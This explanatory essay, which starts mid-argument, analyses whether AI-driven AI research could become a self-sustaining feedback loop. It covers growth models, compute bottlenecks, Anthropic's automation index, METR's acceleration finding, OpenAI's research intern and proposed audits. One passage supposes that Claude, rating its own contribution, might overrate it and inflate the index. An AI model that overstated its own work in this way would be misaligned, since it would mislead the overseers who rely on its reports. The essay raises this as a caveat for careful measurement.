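Here, k is the feedback strength. If k is 0.3, the terms are 1, 0.3, 0.09, 0.027 and so on, and the total is about 1.43, so AI adds 43 per cent to what people achieved alone. If k is 0.8, the total is 5, so AI would be responsible for four-fifths of progress. That could easily be mistaken for an explosion, but progress would still eventually stop if people stopped contributing. If k is 1 or more, the terms never shrink and the total has no limit.

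When k is close to 1, a small change in k makes a large difference to the total. Raising k from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total from 5 to 10, so even a fairly good measurement of k could leave us unsure how large the total will be.

### Adding time, harder ideas and scarce compute

Economists usually start from an equation for how fast technology improves:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ.

Here A is the quality of AI's algorithms and R is research effort. The number λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling effort raises the rate of discovery by only about 52 per cent, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The number β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises.

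Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) R^λ. If a fixed number of people do the research, growth slows as A rises. Now suppose AI does the research, so that R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and what happens depends on whether λ is larger than β:

- If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling of A takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before.
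- If λ and β are equal, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, A passes every limit in less than eight years.

In reality something would stop A before it became infinite, but it could rise a very long way first.

In this model, k is λ/β. If k is below 1 and outside inputs such as staff grow steadily, the growth rate eventually becomes 1/(1 − k) times what those inputs would produce without the loop, as in the simple sum.

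Scarce compute (computing power) makes the condition harder to meet, because AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI's ability, A, and experimental compute, E, so that R = √(A × E). If E is fixed, doubling A raises R by only 41 per cent. The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ/2 − β), so meeting the condition requires λ to be more than twice β. In the third case above, where λ was 0.6 and β was 0.4, growth now slows instead of exploding.

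If AI can't replace experiments at all, the limit is stricter. Once there are more good ideas than the chips can test, better AI adds nothing, however large λ is. But better algorithms can reduce the compute each experiment needs, which has the same effect as adding more compute.

The total stock of compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. So AI could be improving very fast mainly because companies keep buying chips.

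### An estimate of the feedback

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the loop from public data. They asked whether AI progress would accelerate even if outside inputs such as staff and chips did not grow. They call such acceleration "self-sustaining", and in their model it happens when the product of three numbers is above 1.

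1. **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level. The economists assume that both efficiency and effort triple every year, so the ratio is 1.
2. **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. From the relationship between compute and index scores, they estimate that improving efficiency by a factor of e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points.
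3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much one more point raises research effort. They found almost no direct evidence, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

The loop would be self-sustaining if each extra point made research 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it from Opus 4.7 would need to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

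The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, or about 9 per cent for each of the 16 points, which corresponds to a k of about 0.56.

Even that is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain, and note that labour is only one input to research. One study they cite found that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour's share of research effort is also a third, making researchers four times as productive raises total effort by only 59 per cent. That works out to 3 per cent per point, or a k of about 0.19.

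But the threshold also depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates vary enormously. Here is what happens to the threshold if we change that one input:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (frontier-sized models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the economists' choice) | 1 | 15% |
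| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, newest estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough, so the calculation doesn't rule out a self-sustaining loop even on the spring data. In July, two of the paper's authors called the calibration in an earlier version "very loose", according to METR, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

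The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the economists expect the gain per point to be rising. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the jump from GPT-1 to GPT-2. As evidence, the economists cite an Anthropic comparison in which the Claude models of 2025 made better research decisions than people half the time, while Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

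There are also reasons to expect k to fall as AI improves. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can only improve the second. Even if AI cut the second step to zero, the total would still be 50, so efficiency can at most double. The economists call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". METR's tests on the nanoGPT speedrun fit this pattern. Agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human labour kept producing gains at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent.

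Another possibility is that new algorithms only work well with more training compute. In the economists' extreme version, better algorithms stop helping once they require more compute than is available, so a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop improving its AI, no matter how many ideas its agents had.

The loop could also become self-sustaining through money. Better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips, which train better models. In the fuller version of the equation, this economic loop adds to the research loop, so the total could exceed 1 even if the research loop alone didn't. But data centres take much longer to build than software, and local opposition can stop them. At least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

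### Anthropic's automation index

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of work, and a separate Claude rated the level of automation.

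The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. By then AI was at least collaborating (AL3 or above) on over nine-tenths of the work, but none of it had reached AL5.

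Assuming that 26 per cent of the work means 26 per cent of the time, Claude now leads work that used to take 26 of every 100 hours. Even if that work now takes no time, the other 74 hours remain, so the whole job runs at most 100/74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The roughly eightfold rise since 2024 in the code each engineer merges per day is therefore a poor guide to the speed of research.

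The bound of 1.35 covers only the tasks that Claude leads. If AI also doubled the speed of the 64 per cent of work at AL3, and the last 10 per cent took as long as before, 100 hours of work would take 42 hours, a speed-up of 2.4. The collaborative tasks could therefore matter more than the Claude-led tasks in the headline.

The assumption about time could be wrong in either direction. Claude might lead many small tasks and few large ones. It might also run thousands of extra experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run, which would raise the 26 per cent without saving anyone time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. If Claude overrates its own contribution, every number in the index is too high, though the rise since February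 could still be real.

### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic also tracks whether its research is moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR's investigation, published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far that the pace of improvement has nearly doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and used the company's own version of the Epoch index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't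 the cause, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

This doesn't quite contradict what Anthropic said in August. METR compared the pace with an earlier period, while Anthropic compared it with a world without AI assistance. If AI caused just over half of the extra 0.9, the pace without that contribution would have been about 1.45 times the old rate, and AI would have made the work only about 1.3 times as fast. If AI caused all of it, AI would have made the work 1.9 times as fast. METR's comparison also leaves out the help AI was already giving before October 2025.

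Even a true doubling wouldn't show that the loop is self-sustaining. Suppose AI contributed nothing before October 2025 and caused the whole acceleration, and growth has since settled at its new rate. Then 1/(1 − k) is 1.9 and k is about 0.47, with a range of 0.33 to 0.64 across METR's interval, all well below 1. But growth may not have settled. If k were above 1, the first year could look much the same, but the pace would keep rising. METR says that AI's contribution has been growing and that it saw no sign of bottlenecks significant enough to stop further progress.

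METR also asked staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model how much more productive it made them, and the average answer was about 12 times. If labour is a third of research effort, a twelvefold gain multiplies the total by 2.3, so these answers are closer to a pace of 1.9 than they seem. But they come from interviews and informal polls, and people aren't very good at estimating how long a task would have taken by another method.

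The 12 is twice what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Even if research effort really doubled, that step alone would pass the 15 per cent threshold only if the newer model was less than about 4.5 index points ahead of Mythos 5. The models are unreleased, so outsiders can't easily check the gap.

Training compute is also only one input. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If Anthropic did something similar, part of its acceleration came from buying much more AI labour, which counts as an outside input. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell.

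### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set itself a different milestone, an automated "research intern", and said in *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, that it had built one. It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that somebody had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

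The milestone describes what the system can do, not how much faster OpenAI's research has become. An intern who does good work but needs constant supervision can slow a team down. To estimate k, we'd want to know whether researchers finish more useful projects with the system than they would without it, after accounting for the time they spend supervising it.

A chart from the same period, which Willison reproduced, at least shows actual use. The median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents was close to zero in February, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump happened when staff got access to what became GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably thought the agents were worth the money, but spending is an input, and if it quadruples while progress barely changes, the returns are falling.

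Jack Clark forecasts a further milestone, an AI system that builds its own successor. According to *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026), he expected this by the end of 2028 but now thinks 2027 is more likely. If he's right, we will still need to know whether the successor is enough of an improvement to build its own successor faster.

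### Evidence from outside the companies

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents could do whole research projects. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had the papers' original authors judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

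The original authors were well placed to spot weak work. But an agent that succeeds about 78 per cent of the time still fails twice in a row 5 per cent of the time, so two failures are compatible with a true success rate that high. Conferences also reject most papers by people, so the test needs a comparison with human researchers given the same question and time. The result fits the view that agents have automated the engineering but not the judgement. Automating the engineering alone could speed up a company's research considerably, though Amdahl's law limits how much.

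The Epoch Capabilities Index covers the whole industry. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses item response theory, the statistical method behind many school exams, to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. This makes scores comparable even between models that took different tests. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year.

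The index's steady rise of 14 points a year doesn't look like an explosion, but much of it comes from extra compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year over the long run. By the economists' estimate of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase, that alone should add 9 or 10 points a year. Algorithms that become three times as efficient each year should add another 7. The total is slightly more than the 14 points observed, so we don't need a strong feedback loop to explain the trend. It would be much more surprising if companies stopped adding compute and the index kept climbing at the same rate.

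The straight line is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled. One explanation is that METR's evidence includes models Anthropic hasn't released. Another is that Anthropic may have sped up while other companies slowed down, or while it was catching up with them. If the whole frontier began to move at 1.9 times its present rate, we should be able to tell after about five months. It would be gaining about 27 points a year and would by then be 5 points above the old line, which is about the width of the 90 per cent interval around the score of o1-mini, the first model on the line.

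In a sceptical September essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If successive models are no better at building new models, k can't be growing through that route, whatever their scores in mathematics. METR's report is the best evidence against him, although it concerns a different company and came out two months later. Scores on a fixed set of tasks can also stay flat for a while because every model lacks the same skill, then rise quickly once one model has it.

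In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought in the spring that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He also thought the price of renting compute might be rising. It should rise if algorithms improve rapidly while the supply of chips lags behind, because each chip can then do more valuable work. This is a useful check because the companies don't control the data, but ordinary customers who want more from their chatbots would push up the price too.

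### What would count, and what an auditor would need

More data won't necessarily end the argument. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people who disagree about an intelligence explosion start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same figures may not change their minds. Someone who thinks research is mostly coding will see a pace of 1.9 as the start of something. Someone who thinks it is mostly experiments will expect it to level off. It would help if both sides said in advance what they would accept. These are reasonable thresholds for the measures above:

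| Measure | Suggests a self-sustaining loop | Counts against one | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort gained per index point | Above about 15% for several models in a row | Well below 15%, or falling | Spending on staff, experiments and agents, and the compute behind each model |
| Share of work Claude leads | No value is enough, but a share near 100% with a rising pace would fit | The share rises and the pace doesn't | The task records, hours per task, and human ratings of a random sample |
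| Anthropic's pace of improvement | Keeps rising while staff and compute stay level | Settles at a constant rate or falls back | Unredacted scores, training dates and the growth of every input |
| OpenAI's research intern | Teams using it speed up more with each new version at the same cost | Supervision takes up the time it saves | Every task, including failures, with a log of interventions |
| Papers judged by the original authors | Agents match people on questions that affect the next model, at equal cost | New models fail as often as old ones | Blind judging, with human papers mixed in |
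| Epoch's frontier score | The slope rises repeatedly without faster growth in compute | The slope falls when growth in compute slows | Training compute for models since 2024 |

Auditors are starting to get some of this access. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking other measures, including how researchers spend their time and what share of the research budget goes on capital. If AI were replacing researchers, spending on compute should grow faster than spending on pay.

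Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to look for a bottleneck. A company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling both would double progress but doubling either alone would add little, people and compute are poor substitutes for each other, and a lack of chips will soon limit what additional AI researchers can do.

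A randomised trial would measure the uncertain number directly. The company would give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same staff, compute and budget for agents, then measure how much each group improved the training of the next model. Suppose the newer model is four index points better. On the economists' figures, its teams would have to be about 85 per cent more productive for k to equal 1. If they were 60 per cent more productive, k would be about 0.76. The auditors would have to repeat the trial with each new model, because k could rise above 1 while agents found easy improvements, then fall below 1 once those ran out.
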